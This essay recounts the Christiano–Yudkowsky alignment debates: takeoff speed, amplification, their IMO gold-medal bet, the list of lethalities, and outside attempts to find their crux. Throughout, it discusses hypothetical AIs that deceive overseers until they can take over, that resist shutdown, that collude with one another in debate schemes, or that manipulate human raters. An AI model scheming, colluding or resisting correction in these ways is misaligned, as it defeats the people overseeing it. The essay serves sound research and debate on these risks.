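Human evolution was the hardest case for Christiano, and he and Yudkowsky returned to it in November. Yudkowsky imagined an investor who wanted to own the fastest animal. For millions of years, the investor would have funded better cheetahs and ignored human ancestors, whose intelligence did not make them fast. By the time humans could drive faster than a cheetah could run, they were close to controlling the planet. By this analogy, general AI might look like a poor investment until very late.

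Christiano accepted the story but thought it left out the most valuable use of early AI. An AI could help engineers design better robots without being a better robot itself, and nothing in the cheetah's history corresponds to that. An AI that was mediocre at research would already be worth a fortune, so he expected heavy investment in it years before any AI could take over. Yudkowsky replied that once AI could replace people at designing robots, the world would be about to end or would have ended already. Much of their dispute about speed concerns this interval between AI that can do valuable research and AI that can take over.

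### Why amplification needs small steps

Amplification uses trusted AI to supervise the training of its successor, so the gap in ability between the two matters. Christiano had discussed this gap in a 2017 Facebook exchange with Yudkowsky, which readers took up again after the conversations. He agreed with Yudkowsky that a large enough black box would kill people who tried to deal with it unaided. But he argued that before anyone makes an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, people can make one with an IQ of 199. Because gradient descent improves a network gradually, the gap between the best trusted AI and the one in training should always be small. His aim was "to maintain alignment as an inductive invariant", a property that every step preserves, rather than to add it suddenly to a very powerful system.

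Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusted AI can supervise any system up to 10% more capable than itself. Engineers could then reach ten times the starting capability in 25 steps, using each system to supervise the next. But if a new discovery made the next system twice as capable as its supervisor, supervision would fail at that step, even if every earlier step had gone well.

Buck Shlegeris, who worked with Christiano on the 2018 puzzle experiments, guessed Yudkowsky would reply that an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would be very useful, but that nobody was likely to have one. On that view, even the first aligned AI in the chain, however limited, would have to come from a powerful learning algorithm, which might already produce hidden optimizers with aims of their own. Shlegeris added that a chain of imitators would probably be uncompetitive, so somebody else would build the system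 with an IQ of 200 directly.

Christiano answered that the first step needed only a subhuman AI much like the ones that already existed. He said that anyone who thought such systems could not be aligned, or could not take part in amplification, should be able to say so and have that claim tested. Shlegeris, still speaking for Yudkowsky, argued that they could not take part in amplification. He said existing networks were too weak to help much with human tasks, and adding the memory and planning they lacked would introduce the danger. Christiano replied that splitting questions into parts was a relatively easy form of amplification and could probably work with existing models.

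The puzzle experiments later supported him on the narrow point that a weak network can start the loop, but they did not test whether the loop stays safe once the networks can plan.

If one of Yudkowsky's arguments from 2021 is right, the invariant could fail even if ability grows smoothly. He argued that an AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean will behave well because it expects to be caught, but a slightly more capable one that can hide everything no longer has that reason to behave. An overseer one step behind would see only good behavior until the AI turned on it. Gradual progress therefore helps Christiano only if the overseers can find a hidden aim before the AI acts on it, and his methods for doing that were still unproven.

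### Looking for something to bet on

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky treated surprising advances as proof of his own view, though he had not predicted them. Christiano offered to bet on almost any measure of AI progress. Yudkowsky said that he could predict little about the years before the end from his view, and that most of the future was hard to predict. He also complained that Christiano was too vague about which events would count against Christiano's view.

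A bet on economic growth illustrates the difficulty. Christiano was willing to assign a probability above 25% to automation bringing four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky could win a bet against this before 2045 only if it became clear that the world would end too soon for those four years to happen, and the winnings would then be of little use to him.

In November, Yudkowsky thought a new program called EfficientZero provided a present-day test of Christiano's view. It had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play, while DeepMind's earlier program MuZero had used at least 200 million. Yudkowsky wrote that the improvement, if it was as large as it looked, flatly contradicted Christiano's view as applied to modern AI.

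An outside estimate soon suggested that MuZero would have needed only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to play equally well. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought roughly fourfold and twofold improvements, so another fourfold improvement was unremarkable. He also noted that MuZero's designers had not prioritized learning from so few frames. DeepMind then turned out to have a very similar result that it had not yet published. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold improvement over two years did not challenge Christiano's view at all, and later told him, "you win a Bayes point".

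He had, however, brought out an assumption that Christiano agreed his view depended on. If neglected areas of AI can still produce large jumps, Christiano's view requires the technology that leads to world-changing AI to come from an area that isn't neglected. Christiano expected that area to be far more crowded than language modeling was in 2021. He said that once AI was nearer to transforming the world, one big practical success from a clever idea in an empty field would seriously challenge his view.

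### The Math Olympiad

The clearest bet they found was on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in any year from 2022 to 2025. The IMO is a yearly contest in which the best high school students try to solve six problems. The AI had to be built before the contest and work under the same time limits as the students. Christiano, who had been at the 2008 contest, looked up old problems and medal thresholds and put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky, who had spent less time on the question, said at least 16%. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at less than 4%.

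They agreed to settle up in credibility, measured in bits. One bit doubles the odds that a person's view is the better one. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities for what actually happens:

- **An AI wins gold:** Yudkowsky gains log₂(16/8) = 1 bit.
- **No AI wins gold:** Christiano gains log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

Both of them thought gold was unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it a higher probability, so he stood to gain more. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A prediction market on the question resolved yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

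Someone who had trusted the two men equally would now favor Yudkowsky by two to one, while someone who had thought Christiano nine times as likely to be right would still favor him by 4.5 to one. Even these shifts may be too large. Christiano first suggested that observers double Yudkowsky's relative weight if he won, but withdrew the advice when a reader objected that neither man had studied the question closely. The reader would have shifted by about 5%.

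The bet was also a poor test of their disagreement about takeoff, because it was about how soon AI would reach a certain level, and a person can expect AI to improve quickly without expecting a sudden jump. One commenter thought most people working in deep learning would have put the chance above 16%. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the unusual opinion.

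The models' gold medals look more like gradual progress than a jump. In *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the research group Epoch AI used difficulty ratings by the coach of the American team. The coach rated the five problems that the models solved between 5 and 25, and rated the sixth, which neither model solved, 50. Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 in an American contest that spring. Epoch AI concluded that the new models had mainly become more reliable, since each had one attempt and left no gaps in its proofs.

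The contest was also unusually lopsided. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below. Christiano had foreseen that he might lose this way. He wrote in 2022 that one of the four contests was fairly likely to be quite easy for a machine.

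## June 2022: the list of lethalities and Christiano's reply

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, 43 numbered points on why artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would probably kill everyone. He called it a poorly organized list of rants and said the alternative was publishing nothing. Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He stated most of the disagreements without argument. MIRI later published a revised version of Yudkowsky's list that ends at number 36 and replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use" in the two points that introduce the idea.

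By June 2022, Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about whether any kind of human supervision could be enough. In 2018 Yudkowsky had criticized one scheme, amplification. His 2022 list does not mention it, and many of the list's technical points apply to any method in which people judge what an AI does. Christiano didn't defend amplification by name either. He wrote that most of his objections to the list were not part of his central plans. His research assumed that almost everything would go wrong, but he thought much of humanity's chance of survival could come from easier cases.

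Yudkowsky would have accepted an AI that carried out one decisive engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought alignment was possible in principle, and that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that really work. His example of such an idea was the replacement for the sigmoid, a complicated function that most neural networks used for decades although it passed training signals poorly through many layers. The replacement works much better and returns *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. Yudkowsky expected people to face powerful AI with methods like the sigmoid and no second chance to find better ones.

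### Where they agreed

Christiano thought there was a good chance that powerful AI would deliberately and irreversibly take control from humanity. He thought the takeover might be abrupt and leave little opportunity for resistance. He expected no strong consensus about the danger until AI already posed a serious risk every year. In the comments, he put the chance of a singularity, a period of explosive change driven by AI, at about 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He expected a slower takeoff than Yudkowsky did, but still thought AI would probably go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognizable in years rather than decades, and possibly in only months.

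He also doubted that people would respond well. In 2019 he had thought humanity was as likely as not to meet a challenge of this kind, but the COVID-19 pandemic made him less confident. A commenter was more hopeful, because some governments had responded competently to the pandemic at first and others had not, which suggested that failure was not inevitable.

Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought that much safety research missed the hard part of the problem. Christiano wrote that many projects made no progress on the key difficulties, partly because researchers choose problems they can solve. Yudkowsky was harsher, writing in point 38 that nearly everyone in the field worked on problems where they could appear to succeed, and that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise. Four years earlier, he had wanted funders to give Christiano as much money as Christiano could use, though that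 was a judgment about one researcher.

Christiano also agreed with Yudkowsky about inner misalignment. He accepted that training an AI to maximize a reward does not generally produce an AI that wants the reward, and that above some level of ability, an AI with almost any aim might behave well in training to preserve its influence. He thought an AI trained on examples of kindness would be more likely to learn to predict whatever process produced the examples than to become kind. He knew of no alignment plan that was especially likely to work without a lot of revision.

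Even so, they disagreed widely about the risk. Christiano wrote in a comment that he put the risk of losing control to AI closer to 20% than to 99.99%, and that he considered extinction somewhat less likely.

### One critical try

Yudkowsky argues in his third point that people have to get alignment right the first time an AI is capable enough to kill everyone, because nobody would survive to learn from a mistake. Such an AI could be one that people have authorized to build microscopic machines, or one that can escape onto the internet and build something smarter than itself on hacked computers.

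Christiano agreed, but he thought Yudkowsky often slid from this claim to a different one, that people can learn nothing useful about alignment beforehand. Researchers already had small models of alignment failures to study, and they could not yet meet existing standards for understanding networks. Christiano worried that companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures would not force them to solve it. He thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder but had much less effect on the scientific one.

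Yudkowsky had in fact allowed that people could gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but he expected it to be incomplete. In point 13 he considered an AI that changes its behavior to look aligned. Someone who knew nothing else about the order in which alignment problems appear might guess that this one comes in the middle. About half of the problems would then appear only after AIs had begun to deceive people.

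Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they die regardless of the other ten problems, and if they succeed, they can study those ten next. This argument holds only if they can tell when they have succeeded. A training method that merely taught an AI to deceive people more skillfully might look like a solution and leave the later problems hidden. In its work on the diamond in the vault, ARC tried to find a method that would not fail in this way.

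A commenter took a position between the two, arguing that even if researchers learned everything they could from weaker systems, they might prevent only the embarrassing failures. Surprises could still occur once AI was dangerous, and the outcome would depend heavily on how long it then took before AIs could help solve the rest of the problem.

### Whether anyone needs a pivotal act

Yudkowsky still thought that the leading project would have to carry out a pivotal act. He guessed that two years after that project became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. His usual example of a pivotal act was burning all GPUs, the chips that AI developers rely on. He didn't recommend this, but used it to indicate roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He wrote that many proposals fail when one asks how they would align an AI capable of such an act.

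In point 7, Yudkowsky argued that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning actions that would stop other projects from destroying the world and that an AI could perform while still too weak to be dangerous. He reasoned that if an action is easy enough for a safe AI, either people can already do it themselves or it will not stop the next project. For instance, a language model that spread well-informed arguments on Twitter might be welcome, but another laboratory could still destroy the world six months later.

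Christiano called the notion of a single decisive act misguided. He thought aligned AIs could instead reduce the danger by advancing alignment research and demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI was dangerous. They could also use up what he called "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, they might repair insecure computers before a hostile AI could take them over.

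He also objected that a company powerful enough to restrict computer chips worldwide could dictate anything else it liked, and that governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. Persuading governments to adopt such restrictions would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano gave it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gave human survival. He believed Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be for an AI developer to secretly take over the world, and how toxic such a plan was.

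One commenter doubted that aligned AIs would use up the free energy, arguing that people might not trust even an aligned AI to secure their nuclear weapons. People might also refuse to release defensive machines into the environment because the machines would harm wildlife or cross national borders, concerns that would not stop an unaligned AI. The commenter added that some attacks, such as removing the oxygen from the atmosphere, have no useful counterpart that a friendly AI could carry out first.

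A commenter on Yudkowsky's list suggested giving AI a little more responsibility at a time, with each system helping people supervise the next. Yudkowsky asked what these systems would do to stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. The commenter answered that they could do safety research and help set up regulators and monitoring. This answer is close to Christiano's view, and it works only if takeoff is slow enough for institutions to act.

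Christiano's alternative therefore relies partly on the kind of collective response he had just said he did not expect. Yudkowsky's proposal has a problem at least as serious, because it requires one developer to align, on the first attempt, an AI powerful enough to override every government. He explains in the rest of his list why he thought nobody could do this.

### Checking work and producing it

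Yudkowsky argued in points 28 to 30 that people could not check a plan that would save the world. He reasoned that an AI whose plans people can fully understand in some field must be much weaker than they are in that field, and that an AI that can save them must know things they don't. In point 36 he gave the example of someone from the thirteenth century, who could study the whole design of an air conditioner without understanding why cold air comes out, because it depends on physical laws nobody knew then.

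Christiano considered this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thought that in almost every field of research and development, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it.

A commenter made the same argument using mathematical proofs, which are easier to check than to write. The commenter added that people could divide a rating task into parts and have AI models criticize the work. Yudkowsky replied that if the rater is flawed, a more powerful search will defeat the check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one plan in a billion is good and an AI searches a trillion plans, 1,000 of which are good. The checker approves every good plan, along with a small share of the bad ones.

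| Share of bad plans approved | Bad plans approved | Chance that an approved plan is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 | 99.9% |

A checker that approves one bad plan in a million would be excellent at reviewing a few hundred designs by human engineers, but it is nearly useless here. People can improve the odds by making the checker more accurate, as the commenter proposed, or by training the AI to propose mostly good plans. An AI trying to get a bad plan approved would make the odds worse by looking for the checker's mistakes.

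Another participant compared the situation to that of translators hired to correct machine translations, who complained that they had to retranslate the text themselves to find the errors. The participant expected people checking an AI scientist's work on cancer to have the same experience. If the checkers required the AI to think only in ways they could follow, it might not do much better than they could.

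Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed partly about what people would be checking. Yudkowsky had in mind a plan carried out in the world, while Christiano was thinking of research, including alignment research. Engineers can run a program on test cases, but they can't release a swarm of microscopic machines to find out whether it is safe. ARC's vault example shows that Christiano did not believe people could check everything.

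Christiano hoped that people could check enough of AI's research to make use of it before AI became catastrophically dangerous. He thought AI would soon be able to suggest ideas, point out problems with them and propose changes. By the time it could double the pace of AI research, he expected it to speed up alignment research greatly as well, so alignment research need not fall behind. He agreed with Yudkowsky that this did not make the problem go away, since AIs might fail where people had.

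At first, Christiano also wrote that AI would make human alignment researchers obsolete well before it had a superhuman understanding of much of the world. When a commenter questioned this, he withdrew the claim and said people would probably still have something to contribute.

The hope depends on people being able to recognize good alignment research, and both men had complained that much of the existing work was poor. Yudkowsky thought the field could not tell real progress from noise, in which case AI could flood it with convincing papers that solved nothing. Christiano mainly blamed people's motives, such as a preference for tractable problems and little concern for the long-term future. If he was right, researchers who cared about the hard problems could still judge an AI's work on them. Neither offered evidence to settle which explanation was correct.

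### Learning the raters' mistakes

Yudkowsky's twentieth point is about training on human ratings. People make systematic errors, so an AI that predicts their ratings accurately has to predict the errors too. If it looks for whatever will get the highest rating, it will find cases where people are badly wrong. It can also get high ratings by deceiving the raters or replacing them, as he noted in point 18. He had made a similar objection to approval-directed agents in 2015, worrying that people might approve an extreme proposal by mistake.

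Christiano accepted most of this. He thought people probably could not build any reward function that they would want an arbitrarily smart AI to maximize as hard as possible. He added that he was most optimistic about methods whose reward function "gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained". This is the idea behind amplification, though he did not use the name.

In a footnote he listed ten difficulties from ARC's report, including this one. Another was that most known ways of training an AI to answer questions beyond human ability seemed to work only for questions that people could answer with much more computing power. He wrote that this "does not always seem good enough", conceding that even successful amplification might fall short. A third was that some harmful actions have no recognizable effects for many years, by which time the world may be too complicated for people to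 judge.

A fourth concerns engineers who penalize slow answers to encourage honesty. The trained AI may itself search for a method of answering, and the search may take longer than running the method. Suppose it needs 100 seconds to find an honest method that takes 1 second to run, and 50 seconds to find a dishonest one that takes 10 seconds. The penalty favors the dishonest method, which takes 60 seconds in total instead of 101, even though the honest method is faster once found.

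Christiano thought these ten difficulties were as serious as the 20 or so technical ones on Yudkowsky's list, and that about half were the same. Yudkowsky commented that he had skimmed ARC's report without finding the difficulties collected in one place. He thought making such lists was valuable, and said he hadn't done enough of it himself.

Other commenters discussed point 19, in which Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew how to use rewards to make an AI care about particular things in the world, rather than about its sensors or the reward. One answered that the human genome does something like this, since it supplies only crude rewards and yet people reliably come to care about their friends and dogs. Another replied that nobody chose those objects in advance, whereas engineers need to choose what an AI will care about. The first agreed that a method engineers could steer was probably what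 mattered. Engineers would need such a method for an approval-directed agent too, because it has to care about its overseer's considered judgment rather than the rating he types in.

### Human text and human thought

Yudkowsky had once considered exact imitation of people the most interesting part of amplification. In point 32 of the list, he argued that training on human writing would probably not produce such imitation, because words record only the surface of thought and the rest never appears in any dataset. A system that became powerful by predicting text, he wrote, would have to contain intelligences that worked out what people would say, and it would no longer be thinking like a person.

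Christiano found this fairly plausible but not obvious. He pointed out that engineers don't have to choose between copying every step of a person's reasoning and rewarding only the final result. He also thought that five years of progress in language models had raised the chance, perhaps to 50%, that imitating human thought would be economically competitive when AI transformed the world. In 2016 he had guessed that a system built by predicting people's answers would probably be less capable than systems that used the same learning algorithm in other ways.

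In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that people could "definitely train powerful systems on imitation of human thoughts". But he expected such training to eventually produce a powerful optimizer that figured out how to imitate people. He wanted to know whether a misaligned optimizer would appear before or after the system's performance became superhuman.

Christiano distinguished two ways in which an imitator might contain an optimizer. An AI may plan because it is copying people who plan, or it may copy people because it has worked out that doing so serves its own goals. In the second case, it will stop copying them when doing so no longer serves those goals.

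Christiano thought existing language models were much more like the student. He thought it was easier to get a model to plan by having it imitate people who planned than by giving it text it could predict only by planning. He asked Yudkowsky to predict when this would change, and said he would count each stronger model that still resembled the student as weak evidence that the change would come later than Yudkowsky thought.

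Another commenter expected it to come before AI could infer facts about human brains from a broad understanding of the world, such as how brains evolved. A complete description of a brain is very long, but an agent that understands why brains are the way they are could predict people from a shorter description, so training that favors simple models might select the agent. The commenter could not define an observable milestone for this ability, though current models did not seem to have it yet.

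In 2018 Yudkowsky argued that an AI would already need to be superintelligent to imitate people accurately. By 2022 he and Christiano both accepted that imitation could produce a powerful system, and they disagreed mainly about when it would stop being safe.

### From safe training to dangerous use

People can train an AI by trial and error only while its mistakes are survivable. Yudkowsky argued in points 10 and 12 that its good behavior would then have to carry over to a level of intelligence that gave it many new options. He expected abilities to carry over better than alignment, because training corrects false beliefs about the world when they lead to failed predictions but can't correct a wrong aim in an AI that behaves well in every test.

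Christiano replied that no foreseeable way of building AI required such a leap, because engineers would keep training it as its intelligence gradually increased. As in 2018, he preferred a comparison with animal breeding to one with natural selection. He expected that people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the current range of human ability. If the smartest of the friendly people then carefully ran the breeding program, he thought it might plausibly work until far beyond that range. This is in effect the inductive argument for amplification, applied to breeding.

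In point 11, Yudkowsky made the related argument that a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would be too expensive, so an AI would have to apply what it had learned elsewhere to a very different task. Christiano gave a similar reply. He expected early AIs to practice on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, at first alongside many people.

He also doubted that AIs would hide their abilities while waiting for a chance to take over, because training rewards impressive results and would select against an AI that held back. People should therefore see somewhat less impressive systems before any that could build nanotechnology. This is a good reason to expect warning about what AIs can do, but it provides little evidence about their goals.

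One commenter accepted that training would be continuous but argued that the important change is from cooperation to betrayal. An AI would betray people only when it was confident of winning, so engineers would see no earlier betrayals in training to correct. Yudkowsky made much the same argument in the 2021 conversations and in point 14.

There was some evidence that good behavior carries over to new situations. A commenter noted that a few thousand examples of following instructions had greatly improved language models' behavior on a wide range of tasks. Including just 20 or so sample conversations in the prompt also helped. This seemed much easier than teaching a model a new skill. But those models had no realistic opportunity to take over, so their behavior could not show what an AI would do if it had one.

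Corrigibility raises the same difficulty. Yudkowsky compared training an intelligent AI to accept shutdown with teaching a system that has mastered arithmetic to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. The system might learn to give that answer in training, but it would probably add correctly on unfamiliar problems. He also cited MIRI's failure to find a formula for a corrigible agent.

Christiano thought this failure showed little. Society had spent very little effort on the problem, and he thought MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve. This answers the argument from MIRI's record but leaves open whether training an AI to pursue goals also trains it to resist correction. His breeding example suggests that selection can overcome such a tendency, at least at human levels of ability.

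### AIs that check each other

Yudkowsky argued in point 35 that schemes like debate, which set AIs against each other, would fail once the AIs could reason about each other's code. In his example, an AI that wants staples designs microscopic machines, and an AI that wants paperclips checks the designs. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its work. If the checker can verify the commitment, both AIs gain at humanity's expense. In point 34 he predicted that 20 superintelligences with different aims would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

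Christiano thought this misunderstood the proposals. Engineers could use training to select an AI that raises good objections to another's proposals, just as they select a program that wins at a game, so they would not have to rely on the AIs' own interests. He also expected early AIs to be too messy for anyone to read a commitment in their code, so the AIs would have to judge each other by their behavior, as people do.

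He also questioned whether AIs able to do world-changing research would necessarily be able to talk people into anything. An AI with abilities like a human's might become superhuman at research and persuasion at about the same time. But companies would train it mainly for research, give it research tools, and have many copies work together on research. He very weakly expected AIs to be relatively better at research than at manipulation, because research is further from what humans evolved to do.

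Selection does make honest objections more likely while people can reward them, as Google DeepMind's debate experiments later suggested. But Christiano had already agreed that capable AIs with many different aims could behave well in training. An AI selected to raise objections might therefore stay silent when it recognized a real opportunity to pursue its own aims, and he gives no separate reason in his reply to expect it to speak up.

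### How confident anyone could be

Christiano thought Yudkowsky raised many good considerations but drew conclusions much stronger than his arguments supported. He cited two failed predictions, Yudkowsky's bet that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson and his expectation that real AI would come from a small group instead of a large industry.

He also thought Yudkowsky credited future AIs with more ingenuity than he did future researchers. Yudkowsky assumed that an AI would find a way to cause trouble if one existed, but he often objected to one version of a research project and concluded that the whole approach would fail. Christiano argued that to show an approach is hopeless, one has to consider the best version that researchers might later invent.

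Yudkowsky might have had good intuitions that he could not explain. Christiano compared this to two mathematicians who disagree about whether a theorem is true. Each may have sound intuitions from years of writing proofs, but they need a proof to settle the matter. Intuitions from experience of the world should lead to better predictions, and Christiano again offered to compare forecasts with Yudkowsky. In a later review, Vanessa Kosoy listed their disagreement about what makes an argument worth listening to as one of the main sources of the dispute.

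Some of the criticism came from within MIRI. In point 41, Yudkowsky had taken it as a bad sign that nobody else had written such a list. Hubinger called this "ridiculously unfair". He wrote that every core technical idea in the list had already appeared in work by himself, Christiano, Ngo or the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant, and he matched the points to earlier work. Yudkowsky invited him to name difficulties the list had missed. Hubinger replied that even excellent tools for reading a network can't establish that it is safe unless people also know how it was trained, because a deceptive model might have encrypted its deception. Yudkowsky had been trying to list more central problems than that, but he encouraged Hubinger to write up as many difficulties as he could.

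When another reader said they had privately written down many of the same disagreements that Christiano had, Yudkowsky asked why they had kept the list private, and whether people were afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did. Someone replied that people stop proposing ideas when a respected leader tells them their efforts are useless.

Yudkowsky had also written that a world likely to survive would by now have a written plan, and that this one had none. Christiano doubted that most surviving worlds would have the kind of plan Yudkowsky meant. Another commenter said the Wright brothers' plan for flight probably wouldn't have met Yudkowsky's standard. But Christiano agreed that no existing plan had an acceptably high chance of working under even mildly pessimistic assumptions. He wrote that many people hoped to build enough agreement about the risk to delay AGI deployment by six months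 to two years if things looked dangerous, but he did not call that a plan.

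## How outsiders summarized the disagreement

When Christiano answered Yudkowsky's list of lethalities, other researchers had been trying for four years to identify what the two men disagreed about. Most were looking for a crux, a belief that, if changed, would also change a person's conclusion. They proposed several, but the two men seldom accepted one outright.

### Whether training produces a helpful AI

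Alex Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, from July 2018, drew the fullest response. Christiano found serious errors in early drafts, then endorsed the corrected version as a reasonable account of his views. Zhu wrote that many people mistook amplification for a scheme based entirely on imitation, when most of the safety was supposed to come from random audits. In these audits, the amplified overseer examines in depth why an agent acted as it did and punishes any sign of subversion.

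According to the FAQ, Christiano's two intuitions about corrigibility were that it had a simple core that people could easily teach an AI, and that a somewhat corrigible agent would want to become more corrigible. For example, an assistant that worries about being unhelpful will look for ways it might be going wrong, and finding them makes it more careful. Christiano agreed that either intuition could be wrong, in which case he would be far more pessimistic about his whole agenda.

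Yudkowsky responded in the comments with his own guess at the disagreement, which had two critical points. First, he expected gradient descent to produce an AI that mostly behaved as its examples required but had "weird squiggles", ordinary-looking inputs on which it would go wrong. He thought a powerful system's own search for solutions would tend to find these inputs. Second, he agreed that corrigibility probably had a fairly simple core, but thought deference was unnatural for a mind. He compared it to a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime and never reasons its way out of the belief. He thought such a mind could exist, but that training on examples labeled by people would be very unlikely to produce it.

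Christiano agreed that he and Yudkowsky differed on how much work alignment would need as AI improved. He saw more than a one-third chance that alignment would resemble cryptography, where programmers write a library once and then only raise its security settings as computers get faster. He thought Yudkowsky was over 90% sure that it would not. But he did not think their largest disagreements depended on this. Even if Yudkowsky completely convinced him on this point, he would still be far from thinking that MIRI's public position was the right response. He also felt that Yudkowsky had not engaged with his actual hope, an AI that might make mistakes but never an irrecoverable one.

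In 2018, Stuart Armstrong criticized amplification for relying on the judgment of a person, H, whom the AI could manipulate. H depends on copies of the AI to summarize information and predict the results of policies. Armstrong argued that the copies could lead H to almost any decision by their choice of wording, even if everything they told him was true. They could do this without conspiring. If H asks many copies for a plan and stops them all as soon as one offers a plan he likes, distillation favors agents that win his acceptance quickly. Armstrong expected these agents to become extremely good at manipulating him within a few rounds.

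Armstrong concluded that amplification would work only if people first solved other hard problems, such as how to resolve contradictions in human values. Wei Dai pointed out that Armstrong had relied on Cotra's summary, which leaves out corrigibility. Christiano wrote that he saw many possible concerns about his use of corrigibility but did not see why inconsistent values in particular would be a problem, and he suspected a miscommunication.

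As a MIRI researcher, Hubinger was only partly an outsider. His 2020 comparison of 11 proposals does not name a single crux. It asks four questions about each proposal:

- **Outer alignment:** Would people like an AI that really pursued the objective it was trained on?
- **Inner alignment:** Will training produce an AI that pursues that objective?
- **Training competitiveness:** Could a team with a reasonable lead afford the training without losing its whole lead?
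- **Performance competitiveness:** Could the finished AI do the work people want from advanced AI?

The imitation version of amplification does fairly well on outer alignment. In the limit it reproduces HCH, an endless tree of people consulting people, so Hubinger hoped that all the optimization would come from those people. The approval version can't rely on this, because its agent searches for whatever the overseer will rate highly. On inner alignment, Hubinger worried that even an overseer stronger than the model it was checking might miss deception. He expected imitation to be competitive at general decision-making but not at fine motor control, and thought it might fail if hard problems required flashes of insight that a tree of people couldn't reproduce.

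Christiano commented on a draft, but that doesn't mean he endorsed it. The standard in Hubinger's third question is easier to meet than Christiano's, since a team can meet it by giving up part of its lead. Hubinger's standard is closer to what Yudkowsky wanted in 2018.

### Takeoff speed

Scott Alexander treated takeoff speed as the main disagreement in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He published it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in April 2022, after essays on Yudkowsky's arguments with Ngo and Cotra. Alexander argued that this speed affects what people should do now. Researchers would have to finish the theory of alignment before a fast takeoff, without trial and error, whereas they could test weaker AIs before a slow one, and it would make more sense to work on influencing governments and companies.

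Alexander also showed how smooth progress could look sudden. In his example, an AI's IQ triples every year. When it rises from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports an improvement on some benchmark, but when it rises from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a discussion that Alexander quotes, arguing that people can't tell from smooth trends when dangerous abilities will appear. Christiano again answered by offering to make predictions.

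Alexander thought that Christiano was ahead but that opinion had moved toward Yudkowsky. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 69% chance to Christiano's version of a slow takeoff, about 4% less than before the 2021 debate. In a simple survey, the median respondent moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky). These figures measure persuasion, which is weak evidence about who was right.

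After talking to Christiano, Alexander added that Christiano saw about a one-third chance of a fast takeoff. Two months later, Christiano put the risk of losing control to AI at roughly 20%. Even if all of that risk came from fast takeoffs, his estimate of the risk in a fast takeoff could be at most about 0.20/0.33, or 60%. Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic than that, so takeoff speed can't explain their whole disagreement.

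Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", traced the dispute to differences over takeoff speed, confidence in prosaic alignment and standards of argument. By Kosoy's count, takeoff speed affects at least eight of Christiano's 27 disagreements. Kosoy called the two camps "Prosers", after prosaic alignment, and "Poets", who put more weight on solving problems on paper before they appear in real systems. Kosoy identified as a Poet.

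Kosoy also described a compromise between the two pictures of takeoff. Christiano had modeled AI progress as a hyperbola, a curve that rises smoothly but becomes infinite at a definite date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI's ability in year *t* is 20/(20 − *t*), which becomes infinite in year 20. A second kind of AI, designed to improve itself, has ability 4/(12 − *t*). It is less capable until year 10, when both reach 2. When the second kind takes over, ability keeps rising smoothly from 2, but its growth rate jumps from 0.2 to 1 a year, and the date at which it becomes infinite is two years away instead of ten.

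### Whether AI can help before it is dangerous

Rohin Shah proposed a narrower crux, whether an AI that is not yet dangerous can do better alignment research than people. Ngo had also called this a crux for himself. When Ngo suggested having an AI do alignment research as a pivotal act, in his conversation with Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky answered that he would rather have an AI engineer tiny machines. He considered alignment research more dangerous because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

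Shah sent a draft summary of that conversation to both men. In emails published with the Shah and Yudkowsky log, Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "his main argument". Shah had also written that Yudkowsky found it plausible, though unlikely, that a narrow AI could do such research. Yudkowsky called it implausible and compared it to "asking for nonwet water". He thus took a clear side on Shah's crux but did not say that it was the important one. The published version, in the Alignment Newsletter (2022), omits the claim that he found it plausible.

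Alexander reached a similar crux in a later Astral Codex Ten essay, *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*. He asked whether an AI able and willing to destroy the world would arrive before or after AIs aligned enough to help stop it. The dangerous AI would have to work in secret, while the helpful ones would have human colleagues and all the computing power and data people could give them.

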